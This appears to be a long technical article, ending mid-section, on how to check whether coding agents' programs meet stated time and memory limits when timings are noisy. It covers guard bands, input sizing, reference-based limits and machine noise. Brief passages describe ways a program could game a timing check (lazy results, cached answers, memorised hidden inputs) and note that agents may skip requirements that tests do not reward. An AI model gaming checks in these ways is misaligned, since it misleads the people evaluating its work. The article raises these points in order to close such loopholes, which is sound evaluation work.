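# Checking whether agent-written code meets stated time, latency and memory limits when measurements are noisy

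## What a stated performance limit means and how a check of it can go wrong

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and test what it has written. People often give such an agent a performance limit along with its task. The program may have to finish within a set time, answer each request within a certain latency (the delay between request and reply), or stay below a set amount of memory. Checking whether it complies requires running it and measuring, but the measurements vary from run to run. The same code on the same input may take 480 ms once and 510 ms a moment later, because the operating system schedules other work, caches fill and empty, and programs compete for memory.

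The agent's own figures are a weak substitute for an independent check. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran performance fixes that agents had submitted to public code repositories. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had accepted, 18 delivered the claimed gain, 3 fell short of it, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Of 23 rejected fixes, only 6 delivered the claimed gain, but that figure is rough because it comes from a pilot with three runs per fix.

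Besides checking whether a program meets its stated limit, an evaluation should test whether the agent responds to the limit at all. An agent whose ordinary code is fast will meet a generous limit even while ignoring it.

### Four versions of one task

Suppose an agent must write a function that joins two tables, matching each row of one with the rows of the other that share its key, as when a shop matches orders to customers. The function must run in under 500 ms and use less than 300 MB of memory. An experimenter also issues the task with time limits of 1,000 ms and 250 ms, and with no time limit. The memory limit and the rest of the wording stay the same.

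Each of these four wordings is a prompt version, and the bound it contains is the stated limit. One run of the agent on one prompt version produces one program. Fifty runs on each version would produce 200 programs, and the checker has to measure each program several times.

### True values, noise and bias

Five runs of a program might take 480, 485, 490, 495 and 600 ms. The mean, which is the sum of the timings divided by their number, is 510 ms. The median, which is the middle timing in sorted order, is 490 ms. The standard deviation, which describes how far the timings typically lie from the mean, is about 51 ms, mostly because of the one slow run. A percentile is the value that a given share of the timings do not exceed. Four of the five timings are at or below 495 ms, so 495 ms is the 80th percentile.

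A program's true value is the figure that unlimited measurement under the agreed conditions would give. The checker can't observe it and has only a measured value, which differs from the true value because of noise and bias. Noise is the variation between repeated measurements of the same program on the same input. Bias is an error that all the repeats share, so averaging them reduces noise but not bias. For example, if the join has a true value of 490 ms and the checker's machine is 5% slower than the agreed one, the average of a thousand repeats will be very close to 514.5 ms, and the program will appear to break a limit that it meets.

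Some limits on code can be checked without measurement noise. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks rules such as a cyclomatic complexity of at most 10. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, and counting them gives the same result every time. Measured runtime and memory use can vary between runs of the same code.

### Cut-offs and wrong verdicts

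Manufacturing and trade faced this problem long ago and have settled terms for it. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value. For the table join, the limit on the true value is the stated 500 ms. The limit on the measured value is the cut-off above which the checker declares a violation, and it need not be 500 ms. If the checker sets the cut-off at 520 ms, the 20 ms difference is called a guard band. It makes a program with a true value of 490 ms less likely to fail because of noise, but it also lets through many programs with a true value of 510 ms. A cut-off of 480 ms would catch more of the programs at 510 ms but also reject more of those at 490 ms.

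A false violation is a program that meets the limit but is reported by the checker as breaking it, and f is the rate of these errors among compliant programs. A false pass is a program that breaks the limit but is reported as meeting it, and g is the rate of these errors among violating programs. In OIML's terms, f corresponds to producer's risk and g to consumer's risk, because a wrong rejection hurts the maker and a wrong acceptance hurts the buyer.

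The denominators in these definitions are easy to mix up. If 80 of 100 programs meet the limit and 20 break it, with f at 5% and g at 10%, the checker produces 4 false violations and 2 false passes. It reports 22 violations, 4 false and 18 real, so about 18% of the reported violations are wrong even though f is only 5%.

The compliance rate is the share of programs that meet a given limit. In this example the true rate is 80%, and the checker would report 78%. The reported rate is close to the true one even though six individual verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error largely cancel.

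Sensitivity to the limit is how much the agent's programs change when only the stated limit changes. It is separate from compliance. An agent that writes the same 450 ms join under all four prompt versions has no sensitivity, but its compliance still falls as the limit tightens, because the join meets the 1,000 ms and 500 ms limits and fails the 250 ms limit.

### Why "under 500 ms" is incomplete

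The procedures in the OIML guide apply only to a property defined in enough detail to have essentially one true value. "Under 500 ms" does not give nearly enough detail, because one program can have many true values depending on six things the phrase leaves open.

The first step is to identify which quantity is limited, because milliseconds can measure elapsed time, as on a wall clock, or processor time, which covers only the periods when a processor is working on the program. Python's *PEP 418*, the design document for the language's timing functions, defines a clock for each, and only the elapsed-time clock includes time the program spends asleep. A join that computes for 350 ms and waits 200 ms for a disk takes 550 ms of elapsed time and 350 ms of processor time. With several processor cores, processor time can exceed elapsed time, since four cores busy for the same 200 ms use 800 ms of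 processor time.

A memory limit has the same ambiguity. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of performance work on Python libraries, records peak memory above a baseline footprint and the average of that excess over the run. Suppose the process already holds 180 MB when the join begins and the join adds 150 MB at its peak. The join breaks a 300 MB limit if the limit covers the 330 MB total, but not if it covers only the increase.

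Whether a program complies also depends on whether the limit applies to the typical run, the average, every run or some percentile. The five timings above have a median under 500 ms, but their mean is over 500 ms, and so is one of the runs. In programming contests, as *AutoCode* (2025) describes their judging, a single test case over the time limit is enough for rejection. For services that answer many requests, Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on running such systems, recommends percentiles because an average hides the slowest requests. Its example is a service that typically responds in about 50 ms but takes 20 times as long for 5% of requests. If the rest all take 50 ms, the mean is 97.5 ms, so the service would meet an average limit of 100 ms even though one request in twenty took a full second.

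Inputs matter more than anything else for a join. The crudest method compares every row of one table with every row of the other, so two tables of 1,000 rows need a million comparisons, but tables of 1,000,000 and 100,000 rows need 100 billion. A limit that leaves out the size and shape of the tables therefore hardly constrains the choice of method. In an example from real code, Sarıkayak and colleagues report that the speed-up from one model-written patch grew with the input to about 100 times, while its saving in peak memory stayed near 16 times.

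The machine, the language and the installed software are also part of a limit. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, submits each solution to the official Codeforces judge because execution time differs between environments. One exercise on another judge, cited in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023), allows 4 seconds and 655 MB in Python but 1 second and 131 MB in C++. *OptiArena* (2026) states its limits more completely. Its game-playing programs get one second per move, or a tenth of a second in the puzzle game 2048, on one processor with 2,048 MB of memory and no network access.

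A program's first call in a process is often slower than later ones because it has to load modules and fill caches. This early phase is called the warm-up, and Sarıkayak and colleagues start measuring only after timings settle or a preset limit runs out. Whether a check should skip the warm-up depends on how the program is used. A command-line tool that runs once and exits makes a slow first call every time, whereas a server makes one once a day or less.

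Finally, whoever checks a time limit has to decide when the clock starts and stops. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), where models write inventory policies, the prompt gives a target of 30 seconds for set-up, and the evaluation compares this target with the time taken to load the returned module or to construct the policy for each problem instance. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes a clock that runs only during the call to the function that solves the problem. A program that builds a large table while loading would look slow with the first method and fast with the second.

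Real limits tend to leave several of these things unspecified. Qi and colleagues reproduce a test that an agent added to the scheduling software Cal.com, which requires a function to process 2,000 date ranges in less than 2,000 ms. A maintainer suggested 1,000 ms instead. The test specifies the quantity measured and the size of the input, but it relies on a single call on whatever machine runs it. In the printed listing, the clock starts before the loop that builds the date ranges, so the limit also covers preparing the test data. The agent had reported about 70 ms for the new code against 6 seconds for the old. Either limit would catch a return to the old behaviour, but the new code could become ten times slower and still pass.

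### The limit in full

For the 500 ms version of the table join, a complete statement could read as follows.

> Write a function that takes two tables and returns a complete list of matching row pairs. The median elapsed time of a call must be under 500 ms. The peak memory of the whole process, including the interpreter and both input tables, must stay under 300 MB (300 million bytes) in every call. The larger table has 1,000,000 rows and the smaller has 100,000. Each has two integer columns, and every key in the larger table occurs exactly once in the smaller. Each call receives newly generated tables. The test machine runs Python 3.14 with the standard library only, on one reserved core with no other load. You can run your own timings there. The first three calls in each process do not count. The clock starts when the function receives both tables, already in memory, and stops when it returns.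 Importing the module, generating the tables and checking the result are not timed.

Some of the wording closes loopholes. If the limit didn't require "a complete list", a function could immediately return an object that does the joining later, after timing has stopped. If it didn't require newly generated tables, a function could store its first answer and return it on every later call. The time limit applies to the typical call, since an occasional slow join is a nuisance, but the memory limit applies to every call, since one join that exhausts the memory may crash the process. The word "under" excludes a value exactly at the limit, which the convention in the OIML guide permits unless the specification excludes it. This matters when a clock reports whole milliseconds.

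Other choices would have been just as legitimate. For example, a team that runs the join once a night from a script should count the first call. But the checker has to choose before the measurements are in, because whether a borderline program passes will depend on how the limit is read.

### Why the agent must know the conditions

Suppose the prompt gives only a limit of "under 500 ms", without an input size. The agent tries its function on 10,000 rows, measures 40 ms and stops. The checker then runs the function on a million rows and records a violation. This doesn't show that the agent ignored the limit, because the agent met one reasonable reading of it and the checker tested another.

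Benchmark builders often make this mistake. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found that 28 needed repair. The most common defect, present in 57% of those 28, was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests, where the tests either enforced unstated requirements or rejected valid work. One task asked for a faster database query, but its test also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. In 29% of the 28 tasks, the problem was in the environment, for example memory, disk or time budgets too tight for even a known correct solution to run reliably. After the repairs, some agents scored more than ten percentage points higher without any change to the agents.

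*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote the clause of the prompt that states it. This rule suits limit checks well. If a test enforces something that the prompt left underspecified, the prompt is at fault, and failing that test does not count against the agent. According to the same work, agents may also recognise an unstated requirement but skip it because tests give no credit for behaviour they do not check. A checker who sees only the finished program cannot tell such an agent from one that never thought of the requirement. If the prompt states the requirement, failing to meet it counts against the agent in either case.

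A fully specified prompt can fairly be called artificial, because ordinary users do write "under 500 ms" and nothing more. An experiment on how agents interpret vague limits should use vague limits, but failures in that experiment don't measure how often agents disregard a limit they understood.

The agent should be told the conditions, because they define the true value that its program has to keep below 500 ms. It should not be told the cut-off, which includes an allowance for the checker's own measurement error. If the cut-off were 520 ms, an agent that knew this could treat it as the limit.

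The conditions also have to appear in all four prompt versions, including the one without a time limit. Describing the test machine and the timed region hints that speed matters. If the experimenter removed that description along with the limit, any difference between the programs could come from either change. The agent's own working time should also be the same in every version, since it is separate from the program's time limit and can affect the results. Buchanan and colleagues found that extending it closed a gap of 20 percentage points between two sets of tools running the same model, GPT 5.4.

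### Limit checks and speed-up scores

A limit check compares one program with a fixed number. Most recent benchmarks of performance work by agents instead report a speed-up score, which compares the program with a baseline. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) divides the baseline's time by the submitted program's time, so a score of 2 means half the runtime. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) counts how often a model's code is correct and faster than a baseline, and how often it equals or beats a reference solution. Several others appear to have limits but use them for another purpose. *EffiBench-X* (2025) stops any program after 10 seconds or at 1,024 MiB, but bases its efficiency scores on a comparison with human solutions.

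A program can have a higher speed-up than another and still miss a limit that the other meets. If the limit is 500 ms, an agent that cuts a join from 1,200 ms to 600 ms achieves a speed-up of 2 but misses the limit, while one that cuts a join from 520 ms to 473 ms achieves a speed-up of only 1.1 and meets it. A high speed-up therefore doesn't show that code meets a limit unless the baseline's time is known.

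Bias also affects the two kinds of check differently. If the machine runs everything 5% slower, the baseline and the new program both slow down and their ratio stays the same. In a limit check, the measured value rises while the limit stays at 500, so the comparison is off by the full 5%. This is presumably why benchmark builders who use fixed limits keep them loose. *PROBE* (2026) sets its time limits at three times the slowest reference run and warns that stricter ones may not be feasible without full control of the hardware.

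A ratio gives only partial protection, because different machines do not slow all code equally. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-ran the expert solutions from three speed-up benchmarks on four types of cloud machine with the same number of virtual processors and the same memory. The expert's code beat the original in every replay for 91 of 102 tasks in GSO, 470 of 498 in SWE-fficiency and only 48 of 140 in SWE-Perf. Under each benchmark's own, stricter rule for a valid task, the counts fell to 39, 411 and 11.

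SWE-Perf did worst although its measurements varied least. Its typical variation across replays was 1.4 percentage points, against 3.8 for GSO, but its median expert solution changed the runtime by just 0.03%, so tiny shifts could turn a gain into a loss. In a limit check, the risk of a wrong verdict likewise depends on how large the measurement error is relative to the gap between the program's performance and the limit.

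Measured speed-ups are often well clear of the threshold for success. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), an attempt succeeds if its latency is below that of a deliberately degraded system. The median successful attempt improved latency by 62.8%, and only 6.3% of successes improved it by less than 5%. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) handles close cases by requiring a speed-up somewhat above 1, because repeated timings of an unchanged program already differ by about 3% between the fastest and the slowest. When the check is against a fixed limit, results may fall closer to the threshold. An agent told to stay under 500 ms has reason to stop optimising once it sees 480 ms. If many programs end up that close, a measurement error that would barely affect a speed-up score could reverse many of the verdicts.

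Checking a program against a fixed limit also doesn't show why it failed. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) stops each solution after 5 seconds and treats a timeout as a sign that the runtime grows too fast with input size, but a program can time out for other reasons. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, a vote-counting method exceeded the time limit even though its expected runtime grows in proportion to the input, as the target method's does. A requirement can instead limit growth directly, as *BigO(Bench)* (2025) does by stating a complexity class instead of a time. A program in the required class may still be too slow for its user.

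Speed-up benchmarks cannot show whether an agent responds to a stated limit, because they give it no numerical limit that could be varied. *BEST*, a 2026 benchmark, comes closer, with 440 tasks divided into subtasks that have different time and memory limits. But the subtasks also differ in difficulty, so a change in the programs from one subtask to the next may not be a response to the limit. To isolate that response, the experimenter has to keep the task fixed and change only the number, as in the four versions of the table join.

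## Choosing test inputs and the value of the limit

An experimenter who wants to vary only the limit first has to choose the inputs the programs will run on. If the inputs are too small, every program meets every limit, and the experiment can't show whether the agent responds to the limits.

### How running time grows with the input

Finding the duplicates in a list of n records is a simpler task than the table join. One method sorts the list so that duplicates end up next to each other, and another compares every record with every other. Suppose the sorting method takes 0.5 microseconds times n log2 n, where log2 n is the number of times you halve n to reach 1, and the comparison method takes 5 nanoseconds times n squared.

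| Records (n) | Sorting | Comparing all pairs | Time for all pairs divided by time for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 ms | 0.05 ms | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 5 ms | 5 ms | 1 |
| 10,000 | 66 ms | 500 ms | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 830 ms | 50 s | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 s | 83 min | 500 |

When the list doubles in length, the time for comparing all pairs quadruples, while the time for sorting slightly more than doubles. Sorting is therefore faster on any long enough list, even though its basic step takes a hundred times as long. On 100 records, however, sorting takes more than six times as long as comparing all pairs. An agent that tried both methods on such a short list would have good reason to pick comparing all pairs, which takes 50 seconds on 100,000 records.

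Programming contests choose input sizes and time limits to enforce a choice of method. *BigO(Bench)* explains that a problem with inputs of up to 300,000 items and a one-second time limit in effect requires an n log n method. A quadratic method would need roughly 100 billion operations and time out. With at most 1,000 items, both methods would meet the same one-second limit.

### What small inputs hide

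Several benchmarks of code speed have inputs too small for their purpose. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 1,538 Python tasks from four of them: 1,000 from EffiBench, 256 from Mercury, 164 from Enamel and 118 from EvalPerf. Each task comes with a standard solution and a second one that is supposed to be faster. EffiBench and Mercury originally timed each program once, EvalPerf five times and Enamel six.

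The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, one task at a time on an otherwise idle desktop computer. They used the rank-based Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the second solution's timings tended to be lower. Only 94 of the 1,538 supposedly faster solutions, or 6.11%, were significantly faster. The share was highest for EvalPerf, at 13.56%, probably because its builders had looked for demanding tasks and inputs that require a lot of computation.

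Most of the 94 significant differences among the 1,538 pairs are probably real. At the 5% significance level used here, about 77 pairs would show a significant difference by chance even if no pair differed. But 92 of the 94 differences were large, meaning that a random timing of the faster solution beat a random timing of the standard one at least 74% of the time. Chance alone would produce only one or two differences of that size.

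Two of the researchers compared the code of 308 pairs sampled from the 1,444 without a significant gain. In 99 pairs there was no meaningful change to detect: 80 had only been reorganised, 4 replaced some code with an equivalent built-in function, and 15 were identical. The other 209 contained a change that should improve performance, either a better algorithm (183 pairs) or a better data structure (26 pairs), but their test inputs were too small to reveal the improvement.

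One Enamel task asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every triple, and the faster one goes through the pairs and keeps a set of the numbers that would complete them. The longest list in the tests has 6 numbers, so the standard solution tries at most 20 triples and the faster one does at most 14 set look-ups. With 1,000 numbers, those counts would be 166 million and half a million.

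Le and colleagues then had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 tasks (the 209 above and the 1,136 non-significant ones outside the sample). Tests written with DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a significant gain in 24.01% of the tasks, and tests written with GPT-4o in 25.43%. Among the 209 pairs with a known improvement, the shares were 45% and 49%, so each set of purpose-built tests missed more than half of the real differences. Some tests missed an improvement because they exercised the wrong code. In one task, they called a helper function that existed only in the standard solution instead of the function the task asked for.

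The choice of tests also changed how the models compared. On the original tests, code by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was significantly faster than the standard solution in about 6%, 5% and 10% of tasks. On the tests written with GPT-4o, the figures were 26%, 17% and 45%. An experiment on stated limits would have the same problem. If the agent writes better algorithms under a tight limit but the checker runs them on lists of six numbers, the programs from all prompt versions will have similar measurements.

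Good test coverage doesn't prevent this. The tests in *PROBE* execute an average of 97.1% of the lines in sampled reference solutions, which is reassuring about correctness. But a loop counts as covered after one pass, even if a real input would make it run ten billion times.

### Placing the limit in a gap

In the example with duplicates, comparing all pairs in a list of 10,000 records takes 7.5 times as long as sorting it (500 ms versus 66 ms). A natural limit is the geometric mean of the two times, which is the square root of 66 times 500, or about 182 ms. This leaves a factor of 2.7 between the limit and each time. The ordinary average, 283 ms, would be 4.3 times the sorting time but would leave a factor of only 1.8 between the limit and the time for comparing all pairs. Equal factors make more sense because timing errors tend to be proportional to the time measured.

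If the noise has a standard deviation of 5%, one run is enough to tell these programs apart. The 500 ms program would pass by mistake only if its reading were 64% too low, which is more than twelve standard deviations. A 5% bias wouldn't change either verdict.

Some machines give less steady timings. For *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) submitted programs to the online judge LeetCode five times each. Among the 1,268 programs accepted every time, the highest reported time was typically 1.26 times the lowest, but at worst 8.5 times. An error that large could change a verdict even with a factor of 2.7 on each side of the limit.

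The margin must also allow for differences in speed between programs that use the same method. A clumsy sorting program that takes three times as long as the one in the table would need about 200 ms and fail the limit, despite using the right algorithm. Such differences can easily exceed the noise. On ten compute-heavy tasks, Rua and colleagues found that correct code from other models took on average 1.2 to 3.6 times as long as code from GPT-6 Astra. Larger inputs allow a wider margin. With 100,000 records, the geometric mean is 6.4 seconds and the margin is a factor of 7.8 on each side.

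Sometimes the user's needs fix the limit, and only the input size can be chosen. With a limit of 500 ms, both methods pass on lists of up to 10,000 records, and both fail on lists of more than about 63,000. At 20,000 records, sorting takes 143 ms and comparing all pairs takes 2 seconds, so the limit is near the middle of the gap on a ratio scale. Testing at this size only makes sense if the user has lists of about that length.

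### Placing the limit among the agent's usual times

A limit in the gap makes wrong verdicts rare, but compliance with it shows only which algorithm the agent chose. Suppose that when given no limit, the agent always sorts, and its programs' running times on 10,000 records are spread evenly between 60 and 80 ms. When given a limit, it also tunes its code, which makes every program 10% faster. The tuning would raise the compliance rate from 50% to 89% for a limit of 70 ms, but the rate for a limit of 182 ms would be 100% with or without it.

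The finer limit has a cost, because many programs now lie close to it. Suppose the noise is again 5%, the runs are independent, and the checker averages them and compares the result with the limit itself. The number of runs needed to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at 5% grows with the inverse square of the program's distance from the limit:

| Distance from the limit | Runs needed |
|---|---|
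| 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 3 |
| 3% | 8 |
| 1% | 68 |

Before the tuning, about 7% of the agent's programs lie within 1% of the 70 ms limit and would need at least 68 runs each. Repeated runs don't reduce bias, so on a machine that is 2% slow, a program 1% below the limit will still fail. A guard band reduces either false passes or false failures but increases the other.

Where to set the limit therefore depends on which response the experimenter wants to detect. Testing whether the limit changes the agent's choice of algorithm requires one limit that both methods meet and another that only the faster one meets. With 10,000 records, limits of 1,000 ms and 182 ms would work. The agent is responding to the limit if it compares all pairs under the loose limit and sorts under the tight one. If it sorts under both, it meets both limits but shows no response.

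The second pattern may well be common. *BigO(Bench)* asked models to solve contest problems in a stated complexity class, including classes slower than the best one available. When 12 models released in 2024 and 2025 missed a deliberately slow target, their programs were in a faster class than the target in 61% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and in a slower one in at most 12%. This suggests that a generous time limit may not be enough to make an agent write slow code, although the test used complexity classes rather than time limits and these models are well behind current ones. If the agent already uses the best algorithm without a limit, adding a limit in the gap won't change which algorithm it uses.

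The table join has the same problem. At 5 nanoseconds per comparison, the crude method would need 500 seconds for its 100 billion comparisons. It would fail at 250, 500 or 1,000 ms, so these limits can only distinguish between efficient joins. That is reasonable to test, but the experimenter should expect results near the limit and plan for them.

### Measuring growth and sizing the workload

The input sizes so far were chosen using known formulas for the running time. For real programs, the checker has to estimate how the running time grows with input size, and reading the source code can give the wrong answer. *BigO(Bench)* gives the example of a Python loop that builds a string one character at a time. The loop takes linear time because the standard interpreter extends the string in place, but it looks quadratic because each step seems to copy the whole string. If the program keeps a second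 reference to the string, the interpreter does have to copy it, and the loop becomes quadratic.

*BigO(Bench)* therefore infers complexity from measurements. Its software starts with one example input and enlarges it, up to 3,000 times the original size. If the function takes several inputs, the software enlarges them separately and together to distinguish a complexity of n + m from one of n × m. It runs the program ten times at each size and keeps the lowest time. It then fits curves such as n, n log n and n squared to the results and picks the best-fitting class, favoring simpler ones. Finally, it combines the results from the different ways of enlarging the input.

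The inferred classes agreed with a human reviewer's in 84% of cases for time and 82% for memory, with 125 programs in each test. That is too unreliable to decide whether an individual program complies, but it helps in choosing an input size at which the available methods differ clearly in time or memory use. The inferred class can also suggest why a program exceeded its limit. The software also reports the fitted curve's coefficient, so a checker can distinguish a poor algorithm from a good one with inefficient steps.

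*PerfArena*, which ranks language models by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of their code, shows how to pick tasks in which programs differ measurably. Rua and colleagues started with 1,973 LeetCode problems and looked up how long accepted Python solutions take. They kept a problem only if the median time was at least 10 ms, the 95th percentile was at least 10 ms above the 10th, and the times fell into at least 15 separate intervals. They then ranked the remaining problems by the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 10th and took the top 33 at each of three difficulty levels, which left 99 problems. An experimenter choosing tasks for a limit check could apply similar filters to the agent's own programs, since human solutions may vary in ways that the agent's don't.

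Rua and colleagues had to set the amount of work themselves for a separate set of ten larger programs. C++, the fastest language, needed enough work to run for about a second so that its measurements would rise above the noise of the energy meters. The work also had to be small enough for repeated runs in Python, the slowest language, to fit into a 1,200-second job. In one task the median Python solution took about 51 times as long as the median C++ solution, so if the C++ program takes one second, the job has time for about 23 Python runs. Both limits on the amount of work depend on the machine's speed, so changing machines means repeating the calibration.

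The same two bounds apply to a limit check in a single language. The input must be large enough for the fastest program's time to stand out from the noise, and small enough for the slowest program to finish. Thirty runs of the all-pairs method take 15 seconds with 10,000 records, 25 minutes with 100,000 and about 42 hours with a million. A checker can save most of that time by stopping any run that reaches, say, ten times the limit.

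Other properties of an input matter besides its size. Sarıkayak and colleagues vary four kinds of property in SWE-Opt: the size of the data, its distribution (for example, how many values are missing or repeated), its type, and the options passed to the function. They choose a few values for each property and test every combination, up to 24 per task. One task, which trains a classifier, combines two sample counts, two feature counts and three class counts, for 12 workloads.

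The patch whose speed-up grew to about 100 times was measured in such a sweep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed a function that builds overlapping windows over a data series, so that it no longer repeated the step that skips some windows. The sweep varied the series length and the number of windows skipped, and the speed-up was largest for the longest series, 10,000 points. With a short series, both the old and the new code could easily have passed the same limit.

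### Deriving a limit from reference programs

Few tasks come with formulas like those for the two methods above, so limits usually have to come from timing reference programs. *PROBE*, for example, allows three times the slowest reference run. It sets this limit separately for each problem and programming language, using the longest-running test and at least three reference solutions. The rule is meant to stop endless loops and extremely inefficient programs, and it works well for that.

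How well the rule tests efficiency depends heavily on which solutions serve as references. *PROBE* draws them from correct contest submissions and removes those with unusually complicated code, but it has no separate filter for speed. Suppose the references for the duplicates task are three sorting programs that take 60, 66 and 80 ms on 10,000 records. The limit is three times the slowest time, or 240 ms, which excludes the all-pairs method. Adding one all-pairs program to the references raises the limit to 1,500 ms, which excludes neither method.

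Other rules lead to different limits for the same programs:

| Rule | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the slowest sorting program | 240 ms | Excludes all-pairs programs, tolerates clumsy sorting |
| Three times the slowest program of either kind | 1,500 ms | Excludes neither method |
| Twice the fastest program | 120 ms | Excludes all-pairs programs and some clumsy sorting |
| Geometric mean of the slowest sorting program and the all-pairs program | 200 ms | Leaves a factor of 2.5 on each side |
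| Median of the sorting programs | 66 ms | Close calls among sorting programs |

If the limit is based on the fastest program, one exceptionally well-tuned reference can pull it below what most competent programmers would achieve. The geometric mean is the best of these rules for detecting the choice of algorithm, because it uses both methods, but it requires a deliberately poor reference program as well as good ones. It also depends on the references being similar to what agents write. If the slowest sorting program in the set takes 80 ms but the agent's sorting programs often take 250 ms, the gap between the two methods is narrower in practice than it is among the references.

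Limits copied from contests need the same check. According to *BigO(Bench)*, time limits in contest datasets can be badly calibrated for a particular language, and accepted solutions to one problem often belong to several complexity classes. An experimenter can test a copied limit by running a good and a poor reference program against it on the checking machine. The test has to be done before the agent starts work, because the prompt will include the limit.

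### Limits that cover every input up to a size

Some limits apply to all inputs up to a given size, such as "under 182 ms for any list of up to 10,000 records". A single slower input shows a violation, but however many inputs pass, they can't prove compliance, because the longest time found is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

The order of the data can affect running time as much as its length, so testing at the maximum size is only a start. A simple form of quicksort, which splits the list around its first element, needs about n log n steps on shuffled lists and about n squared on sorted ones. If its times match those of the two methods in the first table, it takes 66 ms on 10,000 shuffled records and 500 ms on 10,000 sorted ones, and a checker that generates only random lists would pass it without measuring the slow case.

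Some inputs that make a program slow almost never arise by chance. Python programs often store numbers in a set, which finds each number quickly by computing a position for it. *BigO(Bench)* notes that anyone who knows how Python computes these positions can choose numbers that all collide, and adding them to the set then takes quadratic time. In other tasks, the stated size doesn't fix everything that affects running time. A network of 100,000 points might have 200,000 connections or nearly 5 billion, and a program that visits every connection will take far longer on the second network.

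The slowest input may also be smaller than the maximum. Suppose a program compares all pairs for lists of up to 9,000 records and sorts longer ones, because its author misjudged the length at which sorting becomes faster. It takes 66 ms on 10,000 records, well within the limit, but 405 ms on 9,000. In the table join, two tables of 10,000 rows that all share one key produce 100 million matching pairs. The full-size tables in the stated limit produce only a million, because every key in the larger table occurs exactly once in the smaller. Without that condition on the keys, a promise about all tables up to the stated size would cover cases in which writing out the result is enough to break the limit.

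A reasonable search covers several input sizes, for example the maximum, half of it, a quarter and so on, plus sizes on either side of any threshold in the program's code. At each size the checker tries random, sorted, reversed and heavily repeated data, and any pattern known to be bad for the program's method. Reading the program first helps a great deal because it shows which method the program uses.

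Short code can generate a very large test input. *PROBE* reports that when a language model wrote test inputs directly, very large ones exceeded its output limit. In Le and colleagues' tests, the model writes short code that generates the input, and a single expression produces a string of a million characters.

Running every input many times would take too long, so the checker can time each one once and then rerun only the slowest few. The verdict should use only the new runs, because picking the slowest inputs favours readings that noise has pushed up. If 24 inputs all have the same true running time and the noise is 5%, the slowest of 24 single readings will be nearly 10% too high on average.

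To compare prompt versions fairly, the checker should run every program on the same inputs, generated from a fixed random seed. If it selects inputs separately for each program, programs from one version might get harder inputs than those from another. The inputs should stay hidden from the agent, which could otherwise store the answers in its program. Failures on inputs selected for a particular program can still count as violations if the limit in the prompt applied to every input, but the checker should report them separately from the comparison.

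## Preparing the machine and choosing a clock

Once every program runs on the same inputs, most of the remaining variation comes from the machine. A disturbance such as a virus scan adds noise if it slows only one of twenty runs, but it biases the result if it lasts long enough to slow all twenty.

| Source of variation | Usual effect on repeated runs | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of other work on the same core | Noise, plus bias from services that never stop | Reserved core, no other jobs |
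| Other customers on a shared cloud machine | Noise within minutes, bias if they stay all day | Whole machine reserved, random order |
| Clock frequency and heat | Bias that drifts | Fixed frequency, random order |
| Cache contents left by earlier programs | Either, depending on what ran before | Same preparation before every run, random order |
| Placement of code and data in memory | Bias if the placement stays the same, otherwise noise | Identical or randomised set-up |
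| Processor model | Bias | The agreed machine, or reference programs |

### The shape of timing noise

Timings often don't follow the bell curve that many statistical methods assume. Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, timed four small benchmarks written in Julia and averaged 10,000 measurements at a time. If the measurements had been independent, averages of that many would have formed a narrow bell curve. Instead, one benchmark's averages were skewed and had outliers, another's clustered around two values, a third's drifted upwards, and the fourth's both clustered around two values and drifted upwards.

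Chen and Revels explain this with a model in which the machine inserts delays between a program's instructions. Let t be the time one undisturbed execution takes, and let T be the measured time for n executions in a row. Then

T/n = t + D/n + e/n,

where D is the sum of all delays and e is the error of the clock. The clock's error has a fixed maximum, so e/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. But a longer measurement also collects more delays, so D/n may not shrink at all. If a background service takes 1 ms out of every 50, a join with 490 ms of its own work takes 500 ms, and it will do so whether the checker runs it ten times or ten thousand.

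Since delays can only add time in this model, Chen and Revels estimate t from the fastest measurement. In their data, the minimum settled around one value even where the mean and median jumped between two. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) objects that this method implicitly assumes disturbances are rare and don't depend on earlier ones. But the background service interrupts every run of the join about ten times, so even the fastest run takes about 500 ms. The minimum is also the wrong quantity if the limit applies to the median call.

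Programming contests have the same problem as a limit check because they fail programs that exceed a fixed time. In *Fairness of Time Constraints*, Mareš (2011) re-ran contestants' programs from the 2009 International Olympiad in Informatics on four Linux machines. The standard deviation of the timings was roughly proportional to their mean, so a percentage describes the noise better than a fixed number of milliseconds. With power saving on, one machine also showed a fixed error because an idle core needed time to reach full speed. A fixed error matters most for short programs.

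The distribution of the errors was close to a bell curve on one machine. On another, most timings were near the mean, but 0.2% were more than six standard deviations away, compared with about two in a billion for a bell curve.

### Bias from details that should not matter

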